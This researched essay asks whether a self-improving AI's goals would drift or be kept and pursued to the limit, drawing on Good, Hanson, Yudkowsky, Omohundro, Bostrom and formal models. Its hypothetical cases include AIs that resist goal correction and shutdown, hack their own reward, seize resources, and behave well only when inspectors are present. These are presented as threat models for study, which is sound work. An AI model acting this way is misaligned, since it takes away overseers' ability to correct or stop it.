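# Would a self-improving AI's goals drift or be pursued relentlessly?

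## The single self-improving AI and the question about its goals

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves its own design, uses the better design to find further improvements, and so surpasses human ability. Foom is the informal name for a rapid, local version in which one AI system, small at first, becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Writers who fear foom expect it to end badly because of the system's goals, and they give two accounts of how. In the drift account, rapid self-improvement changes the goals into arbitrary ones. In the fixed-goal account, the system keeps its original, slightly wrong goals and pursues them with growing power.

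### From Good's machine to foom

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

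The argument is about ability, and the machine's goals come in only with that last condition. Good had written about goals earlier, in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This treats the problem as one of choosing the starting goal. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace itself. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This assumes that a machine keeps the same interests after improving itself, which later writers would dispute among themselves. Good offered no theory of whether it would. In the abstract of his 1965 paper,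 he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good's argument does not require one machine to get ahead of everyone else. He did want there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, but he expected this to happen by agreement. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would decide to connect themselves to each other.

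The idea of a single AI system racing ahead of the world took its present shape in a late-2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. They argued in a long series of posts on their shared blog and debated again in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

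Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to rapidly improve one another. It would keep the main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries, then expand into them. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success, and why it should be more believable with an AI in place of the company.

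Yudkowsky based his answer on what he called the protected level. He argued that in the history of life and technology so far, whatever did the improving was left almost entirely unchanged by its own improvements. Genes hardly ever changed how natural selection worked, and scientists built on earlier science with brains that nobody had redesigned. An AI able to rewrite its own source code would have no protected level, since "all the structure of optimization would be subject to optimization itself", and past rates of growth would then be a poor guide to how fast it would improve. Hanson doubted this, mainly because useful innovation tends to come in many small pieces from many contributors. The lack of a protected level also matters for the AI's goals, because a system that can rewrite everything in itself can rewrite the part that determines them.

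In 2017 Hanson described the prototypical case. A small team has an AI whose resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and its performance jumps. The team and the AI can then quickly find several related innovations together, and performance jumps again. (Alternatively, the system crosses some threshold beyond which larger systems have abilities out of proportion to their size.) Meanwhile everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Eventually the system beats the rest of the world combined in at least one key task, such as stealing resources or innovating, and uses that lead to gather resources until it has in effect taken over. The whole process takes between hours and months.

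Someone can therefore believe that machines will soon far surpass people without believing in foom, which also requires one small project to get far ahead of all the others. The exact speed matters less. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, Yudkowsky estimated that a processor core running at two gigahertz performs about 10^15 serial operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He considered that whole range a narrow window, and said his argument would still hold if foom took two years.

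### Goals, utility functions and loss of control

A goal here is what a system's choices ultimately aim at. A chess program gives up a pawn to gain an attack, and attacks in order to win, but winning serves no further purpose. We can say a machine has a goal without claiming that it feels anything. Good made this point in 1962 with the example of homing missiles, which behave as if they were motivated.

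Theorists often write a goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent with utility function U compares actions by their expected utility. For each action it multiplies the number of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the products, and then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises

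Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose U counts the boxes of bolts that a factory makes in a day. The present machine settings yield 950 boxes for certain. New settings have a 60 per cent chance of yielding 1,200 and a 40 per cent chance of yielding 700, for an expected 1,000, so the agent switches. Now suppose that U also subtracts 200 for every injured worker, and that the new settings cause an average of one injury every two days, while the old ones cause none. The expected value of the new settings drops to 900, so the agent keeps the old ones. The agent knows the same facts about the factory in both cases, but it values the outcomes differently.

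The formula separates a self-improving system's abilities from its goal, either of which might change. Greater ability gives the agent more actions to choose from and better estimates of the probabilities, but it does not change U, which represents the goal. An agent can therefore behave very differently after an upgrade even though its goal is the same.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Foom would cause an extreme form of this, since nobody outside the system could intervene. But loss of control does not by itself determine the outcome. During the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote a post about the factors that let one competitor dominate the rest, and in the first version he called such an outcome "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe a system's final goals and behaviour. He told Hanson that a mind stronger than every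 other could be quite friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do", and Hanson reworded the sentence. On Yudkowsky's usage, the danger of foom depends on the system's goals when people lose the ability to change them.

### The dispute over drift

In Yudkowsky's default case, a self-improving AI's goals may drift at first and then become fixed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he supposed that researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. It makes changes that are improvements on balance "but may introduce value drift". Then it grows smart enough to guarantee the effects of its own modifications, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". He hoped instead for an AI that would never make a change that might alter its goals, under a guarantee strong enough to survive a billion successive modifications.

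One reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* asked whether the problem was that a self-improving AI's goals always threaten to drift far enough from humanity's to endanger the species. Another asked why the goals would freeze, and wondered whether the absence of competitors was the reason. The usual argument for expecting goals to freeze is that an agent judges any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, which is why Omohundro (2008) expected such systems to "exercise great care in modifying themselves".

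Hanson (2017), in *An Outside View of AI Control*, discussed how people might keep control of AI if foom does not happen. On 4 October he added a note on what he took the worry about foom to be. In the usual account, he wrote, people lose all control over a single, enormously capable system, whose goals then "quickly drift to a random point in the space of possible goals", and this kills humanity. A commenter replied that this seemed very wrong because the concern "is not about goals drifting; it is about them being relentlessly pursued". A more charitable suggestion was that Hanson meant drift relative to what people had believed the goals to be, in which case the goals need not change at all and people simply learn that they were mistaken about them.

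Hanson kept to his description in *Foom Update* (2022), where he wrote that foom happens through an AI's self-reflection and self-modification over days to weeks, and that the self-modification "also produces large and unpredictable changes to its effective values". A reader again objected that it was misleading to present drift as the top concern. This reader thought the greater worry was a mistake in the initial goals, or in the rules by which the system generates its goals, and that most people who worry about foom would probably agree. Someone replied that "value drift" seemed a suitable name for a specification that works well in familiar situations but turns deadly once the system is much more capable.

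The reply shows that much of the dispute is about what "drift" means. A specification that was always going to turn deadly at high capability is a mistake in the initial goals, which the objector had contrasted with drift. Hanson's word "effective" allows the same ambiguity, since the goals that a system's behavior effectively serves can seem new when only its capabilities are new. His own use of the term also varied. In an August 2017 Twitter poll on why AI risk might be a priority now, he had listed "value drift" as one of the alternatives to foom and described it as a default future with bad values.

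Neither side fully describes what people feared. Yudkowsky's 2008 text supports Hanson on the first stage and his critics on the second. The claim about what most worriers believe was one commenter's expectation, with no survey behind it. Besides arguing over the word, the two sides disagree about whether U changes. If goals stay the same, the outcome depends entirely on whether the starting goal was right, but even a perfect starting goal gives no protection if self-improvement scrambles it.

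### Three things that "drift" can mean

Suppose a firm installs an AI in its bolt factory and tells it to raise output. The engineers define the goal as the number of boxes that pass a counter at the end of the line each day, currently 1,000. The firm wants sound bolts that it can sell, made without harm to its workers or neighbours, but nobody writes this down because everybody takes it for granted.

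The AI then goes through three upgrades. The first improves its scheduling, the second lets it redesign the production line and its own software, and the third lets it act outside the factory by buying, hiring and signing contracts. The invented figures below show what the counter might record under each meaning of drift.

| Boxes per day | The goal itself changes | The goal stays, the results depart from what the firm wanted | Behaviour stops serving any one goal |
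|---|---|---|---|
| After the first upgrade | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| After the second | 1,300 | 1,300 | between 700 and 1,400 |
| After the third | 0 | 40,000 | between 200 and 1,500 |

**The goal itself changes.** While rewriting its software for the second upgrade, the AI changes how it learns, and "keep the machines running", once a rule of thumb for raising the bolt count, replaces the count as its goal. At first no one can tell from the output, because running the machines still makes bolts. The third upgrade lets the AI act on the difference. Cutting steel wears machines out and forces stoppages, so it cancels the steel orders, signs long contracts for electricity and lubricant, and runs the line empty day and night. The bolt count falls to zero. An engineer who could read the goal in each version would find the change at the second upgrade, well before the count fell. Nothing in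 the order to make more bolts pointed towards running empty machines, and a different error in the rewrite would have produced a different goal. This is the sense that fits Hanson's random point in the space of possible goals.

**The goal stays the same, but the results depart from what the firm wanted.** Here the AI maximises the number on the counter throughout. After the first upgrade, it does this by planning the shifts better, which delights the firm. After the second, it discovers that thin, uninspected bolts raise the count just as well as sound ones. After the third, it buys up the region's steel and power and stops anyone from switching off the line, since a stopped line adds no boxes. The count rises at every step, and an engineer comparing the versions would find the same goal in each. The only warnings would be things the counter doesn't measure, such as returned bolts, an exhausted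 workforce and a town short of electricity.

In the formula, U stays constant while the list of possible actions grows. Let W be the rule, never written down, that scores outcomes by what the firm really wanted. While the AI can do little more than plan shifts, the action that scores best on U also scores well on W. After the third upgrade, the AI can choose from far more actions, and the one that scores best on U is a disaster by W. The goal was misspecified from the first day, but this did no harm at the time. The 2022 defender of the term "drift" applied it to this case, while the 2017 commenter who spoke of relentless pursuit was describing the same AI but would not use the term.

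**Behaviour stops serving any one goal.** This time the upgrades add parts that learned separately, one to fill orders, one to save power and one to satisfy safety inspectors, and control passes among them. The AI pays to convert the line from bolts to screws on Monday, from screws to nails on Tuesday, and from nails back to bolts on Wednesday. The part in control each time counts its conversion as an improvement, but by Wednesday night the factory is making bolts again and has paid for three conversions. No utility function over products can describe this, because it would have to rank screws above bolts, nails above screws and bolts above nails. The system has lost coherence, the degree to which its actions all serve the same goals. An observer would see the count rise and fall with no trend, and the damage would look like a series of accidents.

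The third case can be hard to tell from the other two. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a detailed fictional scenario about advanced AI, includes the possibility of an "if-else compromise", in which a system pursues one goal in some contexts and another goal otherwise. For example, the factory's AI might raise output whenever inspectors are in the building and buy electricity for itself at night. A night watchman might conclude that its goal changes at dusk, or that it has no settled goal. But it may equally have had one goal all along, with a condition about inspectors. U would then never have changed, and this would be the second case again. The output records fit all of these explanations. To choose between them, the engineers would have to vary the conditions, for instance by sending inspectors at night, or find a way to read the goal inside the system.

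## The view that its goals would drift to arbitrary values

The argument for drift begins with how a self-improving AI would choose its upgrades. Suppose it rewrites part of its software, tests the new version on a range of tasks and keeps it if the scores go up. These tests measure ability, so an edit that raises the scores but also shifts the goals slightly will pass, because the AI will at first behave much as it did before, as in the bolt factory. The new version then designs the next one and judges the candidates by its own shifted goals. It may take great care to preserve those goals, as Omohundro expected, but they already differ from the original ones. Each generation adds an error to those it inherited, and in a foom hundreds of generations might pass before anyone outside had examined one.

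This argument is strongest for systems that learn. In a trained neural network, the same numbers store the abilities and determine what the system aims at, so an edit meant for one can easily disturb the other. Hanson, however, wrote in *Foom Update* that recent AI systems, as of 2022, kept their values "quite simple and very separate from the rest of the system" and had done almost no self-improvement, so he found little in them to support a fear of large drifts. His point about separateness describes the rule that scores a system's outputs in training better than it describes what the trained system ends up aiming at. His point about self-improvement may not hold for much longer. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with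 no human involved.

### Who asserts drift and who reports it

The claim that goals would end up at a random point is stated mostly by people who doubt it. Hanson described it as other people's usual concern. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a reply to the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Among the ideas he had often heard from people around the institute, he listed the fear that an AI with roughly human values would "rapidly diverge into something with little or no respect for human values". He disagreed with the idea and said he was not quoting anyone in particular. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel* objected to the paraphrase, writing that the main problem was how hard it is to give an AI roughly human values at all, which most programmers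 underestimated. Hanson received much the same objection in 2017.

Writers who themselves assert that goals could change make more modest claims. Yudkowsky expected drift only in an early, haphazard stage. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, argued that any learning may change what a system in effect pursues. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Rogue AIs*, thought that future AIs could acquire goals people would not endorse, and called their discussion of this the most speculative part of their work. All of them give reasons why goals might change, but concluding that goals would become arbitrary takes a further step, which is easiest to examine with some geometry.

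### Orthogonal in a high-dimensional space

In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson (2023) restated the feared scenario. An AI's owners have tested it well and its behaviour matches their goals, but after the explosion its behaviour becomes "nearly maximally non-aligned", by which he meant "orthogonal in a high dim space". He accepted that this was logically possible but was disappointed that so many people gave it a high probability. The scenario is not limited to drift, because he allowed that the system might have formed divergent intentions before the explosion and hidden them.

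We can write a goal as a list of n weights, one for each feature of the world that a system might favour or disfavour, such as bolts, spare steel or injured workers. The list defines an arrow in n-dimensional space. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling every weight would leave the system's choices unchanged, so we can scale every arrow to a length of 1. We can then compare two goals by multiplying their weights feature by feature and adding up the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the goals are identical, 0 if the arrows are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if the goals are opposite.

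To compare the original goal with one picked at random, we can rotate the axes so that the original arrow lies along the first of them. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is then the random arrow's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n and a coordinate has a typical size of about 1/√n. That is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, where the corresponding angle is more than 89 degrees. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one. A randomly chosen goal would therefore almost never be the reverse of ours, so the AI in this scenario is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them.

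An AI could also reach such a goal gradually. Suppose each upgrade's goal has a cosine of 0.99 with the previous version's, a turn of about 8 degrees, and the direction of each turn is random and independent of the earlier ones. The new arrow is 0.99 times the old arrow plus a short arrow at right angles to it. On average, the short arrow doesn't change the cosine with the original goal, so each upgrade multiplies the expected cosine by 0.99, and after k upgrades it is 0.99^k. The table also gives the results for a cosine of 0.999 per upgrade.

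| Number of upgrades | Expected cosine with the original if each keeps 0.99 | If each keeps 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

If each version's goal has a cosine of 0.99 with the previous version's, and goals have 10,000 dimensions, then after 500 upgrades the expected cosine with the original goal is smaller than the typical cosine for a goal picked at random. Knowing the original goal would then barely help predict the current one. But an engineer who compared each version only with its predecessor would find a cosine of 0.99 every time.

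According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark used the same arithmetic to warn that an alignment technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate falls to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations and around 60 per cent after 500. The implication depends on what "accurate" means. If the technique has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing the goals on intact each time, there is about a 60 per cent chance that they are still intact after 500 generations. If it instead preserves 99.9 per cent of the goals each time, every system will have lost about 40 per cent of the original goals by then.

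Small differences in fidelity have large effects over long chains of upgrades. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would survive a billion modifications. In this model, the expected cosine stays above 0.99 after a billion upgrades only if each upgrade reduces it by less than about one part in a hundred billion.

The calculation assumes that the goals are weights on a list of features that stays the same from version to version. This assumption fails if the AI revises its model of the world. The calculation also assumes that every upgrade causes an error of the same size, in a direction unrelated to the earlier errors, and that nothing pulls the goals back toward their original values.

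Even imperfect correction would keep the AI's goal close to the original. Suppose that after each upgrade the engineers compare the new version's goal with the original and undo half the angle between them. The angle then stops growing at a little over 9 degrees, a cosine of about 0.987. The engineers would need a reliable record of the original goal, a way to read the current one, and enough time between upgrades to use both, which they would not have during foom.

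Correlated errors could make the drift much faster. If every upgrade turned the arrow the same way, the angles would add up, and the arrow would reach a right angle after 11 upgrades instead of several hundred. Errors that tended to reverse one another would keep the goals near their starting point. If each upgrade pulled the goals towards one particular alternative, they would settle there. That might be far from the original goals, but someone who understood the pull could have predicted it.

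### How a learning system's goals could change

Herd and colleagues described four ways an upgrade could disturb an AI's goals, and argued that protecting the AI against one tends to expose it to another.

**Motivation drift** is a change in what the agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In people, whatever reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself, which is how we come to pursue money and some people come to pursue stamps. The obvious remedy is to fix an AI's goals in its code and make it calculate from scratch how well each action serves them, so that things that merely predict success can't become goals.

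**Representation drift** is a change in how an agent interprets the world, and it can alter what a fixed goal leads the agent to do. Someone who decides that cows count as pets will start protecting cows, even though they value pets as much as before. An AI whose fixed goal is human happiness might begin by making people happy in conventional ways, then conclude as it learns more that forcing heroin on them works better. Fixing the goal in code makes this danger worse, because the AI's behavior then depends entirely on one definition. Humans are less vulnerable because the process behind motivation drift can make an activity a goal of its own. For example, a Christian who loses their faith often still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor.

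In **motivation hacking**, an agent deliberately edits its own motivation system so that its goals become easier to satisfy. Herd and colleagues compared this to the offer of an implant that would keep a person in ecstasy, with pauses only long enough to meet their physical needs. Someone who judged the offer by their current goals would refuse, since they would stop pursuing those goals, but someone who maximised their total future reward would accept. An AI that always predicted the state of the world and scored it by its present goals would also refuse, but predicting whole states of the world for every decision takes vast computing power. Herd and colleagues suggested a compromise in which learned estimates, which need less computing power, guide the system's thoughts and full predictions govern its actions. They concluded that preventing motivation hacking seems possible in principle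 but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

In **representation hacking**, an agent corrupts its picture of the world while leaving its motivation system unchanged. For example, an agent that values fluffy rabbits might decide to simulate them because that is easier than looking after real ones. Scoring predicted outcomes by a fixed goal doesn't protect against this, because the agent applies the score to a false picture.

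These arguments rest largely on comparisons with human psychology and on reasoning about possible designs, and no tests of self-improving machines support them. The list supports the drift picture less fully than its title suggests. In the heroin and rabbit examples, the goal as written stays the same while the agent's understanding of it changes, or its evidence about whether it has succeeded. These examples resemble the factory that kept maximising its bolt count at least as much as the one whose goal changed.

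Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on real changes of goal, particularly intrinsification, their name for the process by which something wanted as a means becomes an end. Having money usually coincides with getting what one wants, so the brain links the two until money alone can activate its reward system. They thought the same could happen in reinforcement learning, which works similarly by training an AI to repeat whatever earns a high score. If certain conditions regularly accompany success, the AI may come to seek them for their own sake, as did the factory AI that ended up running its machines empty.

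On their account, this drift requires a system that keeps adapting after its initial training. They expected most useful systems to keep adapting, because people would want AIs that improve over time and would replace old ones with new ones built on different designs and data. Groups of AIs could also drift, since agents might imitate one another, or competition might favour agents with certain goals until those goals became common. Goals could drift in all these ways without foom. A single self-improving AI would face no competition from rivals, though its candidate successors might still compete.

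### Why goals that nobody chose could be dangerous

An AI whose goals were unrelated to human goals might still kill people, even though it had nothing against them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes this step in its statement of the argument for catastrophe, where "randomly aberrant goals" would probably be bad enough to cause extinction. The usual reasoning starts from the fact that humans can live only in narrow conditions. They need breathable air, a certain range of temperatures, and land on which to grow food. A powerful system rearranging the world for an unrelated purpose would have no reason to preserve these conditions, and a great many rearrangements would destroy them.

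Most goals give a system some reason to resist interference. Hendrycks and colleagues cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that has to fetch coffee, which has a reason to preserve itself because it cannot fetch the coffee if it ceases to exist. They contrasted such systems with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but do not work against the people cleaning them up.

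They also pointed out that an unintended goal need not be a problem as long as people have enough power to prevent the harm. Hanson relied on a similar point in his 2023 essay. He expected a future economy of many AI ventures, some of which would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thought people as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. Drift in one system among many mainly harms those who depend on it, whereas in a foom nobody can stop the system that drifts.

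### From changed goals to random ones

Nobody knows how much of its goals a self-improving AI would keep at each upgrade. The figure of 0.99 is an illustration, and measurements of drift in current systems do not supply a value for systems that redesign themselves. If the figure were 0.999 and the intelligence explosion took 50 upgrades, the final goals would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original ones. They might not be safe, since the difference could concern something people need, but they would be far from random.

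The causes of change also push goals in particular directions. Intrinsification favours whatever usually accompanies success, which for many tasks includes money, computing power and continued operation. Motivation hacking leads towards a high reward signal and a long life in which to receive it. Competition favours goals whose holders spread. Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early example of a learning system that moved in the direction of its input. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, began writing hateful messages within 24 hours because trolls taught it to. The direction of that change was not random, though one could dispute whether Tay had goals at all.

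Drift with a bias is in some ways worse than random drift. Successive errors reinforce one another, so the goals can move much faster than in the calculation with independent errors. Many of the likely resulting goals also involve gathering resources or avoiding interference, so they conflict with what people want more directly than an average random goal would. Herd and colleagues observed that even an AI interested only in its own reward signal could threaten humanity, since eliminating people is the only certain way to stop them from interfering. However, engineers would know what to look for, which they would not with random drift. They could check each version for a growing interest in money or computing power.

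A commenter on *An Outside View of AI Control* saw little difference between something random and something whose randomness has an unknown bound. This is fair before anyone has studied a system, but people can learn the bound by experiment, so "random" partly describes what they have not yet found out. The distinction is less useful in a foom, because the intelligence explosion might be over before they had learned anything.

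### Goertzel on goal stability

Goertzel accepted part of the case for drift but rejected its conclusion. He very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a practical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, "would never veer too far from its initial goal". He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to such a proof, but it needed far too much computation to run in practice. He strongly suspected that any system reaching high intelligence with realistic resources would have "a nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability". He added that a proof might not help much, because nobody knows how to turn an everyday notion such as safety into a precise goal.

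Goertzel was not confident that an AI's goals would stay fixed, but he doubted that a departure from them would be so disastrous. He argued that human values are fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will probably keep changing together with AGI. He thought great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connectedness that works against crushing other beings, which would bias any drift in a favourable direction, though he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. He also had no strong sense of how likely a rapid takeoff was to turn out well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

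History shows that human values can change a good deal without catastrophe, but those changes happened while the design of human brains stayed much the same. That shared design may have kept the changes within bounds. An AI with no protected level, free to redesign its own mind, would lack that limit.

Goertzel proposed experiments instead of proof. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, household robots and video-game characters, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. The plan depends on the early systems remaining harmless while people study them. Goertzel expected this because he thought the path to the level of a highly intelligent human would be somewhat gradual, and that a rapid takeoff was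 very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached that level.

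## The view that its original goals would be kept and pursued to the limit

The drift and fixed-goal accounts both start with an AI deciding whether to adopt a change to itself. In the drift account, the AI keeps whatever scores well on tests of ability. In the fixed-goal account, it also predicts what the changed version would do and judges whether that would be good by its current goals. An AI that does this has a reason to reject almost any change to its goals.

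### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he said self-modification requires great care because its effects last for the rest of a system's existence. A faster algorithm would keep helping the system, but a subtle change of goal would keep doing harm by the standard of its present goals. His example was an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It would then work against its original goal.

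Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. If it keeps this goal, it will make 1,000 clips. If it switches to wanting staples, it will make 5,000 staples and only 10 clips, left over from work already under way. The AI has to choose before the switch, while it still wants clips, so it compares 1,000 clips with 10 and keeps its goal. It gives the staples no weight, even though it knows it would value them after the switch.

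The argument applies to whatever goal the AI currently has. If an accident had already turned the AI into a staple maker, it would refuse to turn back for the same reason. Whether it refuses a change also depends on the possible gain and the risk to its goal. Suppose an upgrade would double the output to 2,000 clips but carries a probability p of turning the AI into the staple maker. The expected number of clips is 2,000(1 − p) + 10p, which exceeds 1,000 as long as p is below about 0.5. An agent that had to decide at once would accept nearly even odds of losing its goal. If checking the upgrade first would reduce its output by only a few clips, it would check, which is why Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything.

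Yudkowsky usually makes the argument with a thought experiment about a pill. In the version in *Preference stability*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and expects that he would murder some if he took it. The page adds that less advanced agents may not understand which modifications lead to which outcomes. Such an agent would take an upgrade that preserved its goals, but it might not be able to find one.

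Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, so the clip maker would switch from buying steel wire to buying aluminium if that made more clips. Bostrom thought that for software this reason is more fundamental than self-preservation. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, so no particular copy needs to survive as long as something with the same goals does. A self-improving AI could therefore accept being replaced by a very different successor if the successor also had the goal of making clips.

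Both writers listed exceptions. Omohundro mentioned an agent whose utility function refers to the utility function stored inside it, and an agent for which storing the whole function takes too many resources. His third exception, credited to Carl Shulman, was an agent in a conflict that adopts a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and shows it to its opponent to deter an attack. Omohundro considered these odd cases. Bostrom's list was similar but put more weight on other agents. For example, an AI might adopt keeping promises as a final goal if potential partners could inspect its goals and would otherwise refuse to deal with it. He also observed that people often let their goals change, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love it. There are also objections that a capable agent need not care about its future goals at all.

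### Three ways to evaluate a change

The clip maker declined the switch because it foresaw that its later self would make staples and judged that future by its present goal. An agent could fail at either step. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out what would happen in each case in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses an action in the world at every step, along with the utility function it will have at the next step. It values a plan by adding up the utility it expects at each future step, with later steps counting for less. Everitt and colleagues defined three agents that differ in which utility function they use for this sum and in whether they foresee that a change of goal will change their behaviour. The three agents give these results in the clips and staples example, with one point per item.

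| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to serve | Keep the clip goal | Switch to staples | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | the goal it will have then | 1,000 | 5,000 | switches |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present goal | the goal it will have then | 1,000 | 10 | keeps clips |

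The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues showed that it modifies itself whether or not it foresees the effect on its behaviour. Adopting a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens would score even higher than staples, because utilities in the model run from 0 to 1 and no plan can beat that. They imagined a general-purpose AI that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it make this change by typing a command. Chess then no longer affects its utility, and it only needs to make sure that nobody restores the old function. Everitt and colleagues thus derived as a theorem the motivation hacking that Herd and colleagues described.

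The ignorant agent cares about clips but assumes it will keep making them whatever it does to itself, so it rates every self-modification the same as leaving itself alone. It has no desire to change its goal, but nothing stops it from accidentally doing so or damaging its own circuits.

Only the realistic agent keeps its goals. According to the theorem, if the agent begins by acting optimally for its original utility function, then at every later step its current version will choose an action that scores as well on that function as the action the original agent would have chosen. An optimal agent would not adopt a version that would act worse, by the original function, in some situation that could arise, because leaving itself unchanged would have a higher expected score. The same reasoning applies to every later modification. The agent can still make changes that do no harm by its original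 goal, such as running the same decisions faster.

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, an ability that a self-improving AI would lack according to the view that its goals would drift. Everitt and colleagues described it as "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original goals, because such agents are defined as maximising exactly that. The theorem adds to Omohundro's argument the conditions it needs, which are that the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues warned that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the other two kinds of agent. They also warned that the standard setup of reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises the reward it receives at each step, gives it an incentive to change its goals.

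If a realistic agent's first goal is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. This resistance can defeat even a design meant to avoid the problem. Suppose the designers give an AI a rough goal and have it refine the goal by learning more about what people want. Each refinement replaces the AI's current utility function, and the AI would prefer to switch the learning off because the replacement looks like a loss when judged by the current function.

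### Why an agent with modest goals might take everything

An AI that kept its goal could still be harmless if it made 1,000 paperclips a day forever and left everything else alone, so a fixed goal isn't enough to explain why it would expand. Bostrom's explanation is that matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose. In one of his examples, an agent wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility keeps checking as long as nothing else offers it more. An agent that cared only about its home planet could likewise use the rest of the universe as material for better computers and stronger defences.

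Bostrom attached two conditions to this. Expansion has to take few resources, which requires advanced technology, and an agent with rivals of similar power may find that expanding isn't worth the resources it would take. An AI that went through a foom would meet both conditions, since it would have no such rivals and would either have the technology or soon develop it.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts part of this into a mathematical model. It divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a utility function that adds up a score for each. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens, as a clip maker might be indifferent to the region where people live. Suppose the agent could use otherwise idle resources to start a project in such a region, like building solar panels, that would replace everything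 it used and yield extra resources. Adding the project to its plans can't lower its total score, and raises it whenever the extra resources make a better action possible elsewhere. The agent will take the resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

Some critics had argued that powerful AIs would behave ethically because cooperation is also useful for most goals. In the model, agents do trade and cooperate, but only while this brings them more than taking the resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that their theorems are simple and that real regions are not independent of one another. They compared their predictions to those of a person playing chess against a much stronger program, who can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will win.

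### A small error under great force

Even an AI that takes everything would be harmless if its goal matched what people want. In the fixed-goal picture, the goal is slightly wrong, so defenders of that picture have to explain why a slight error would matter so much. A model with two goods shows how it could.

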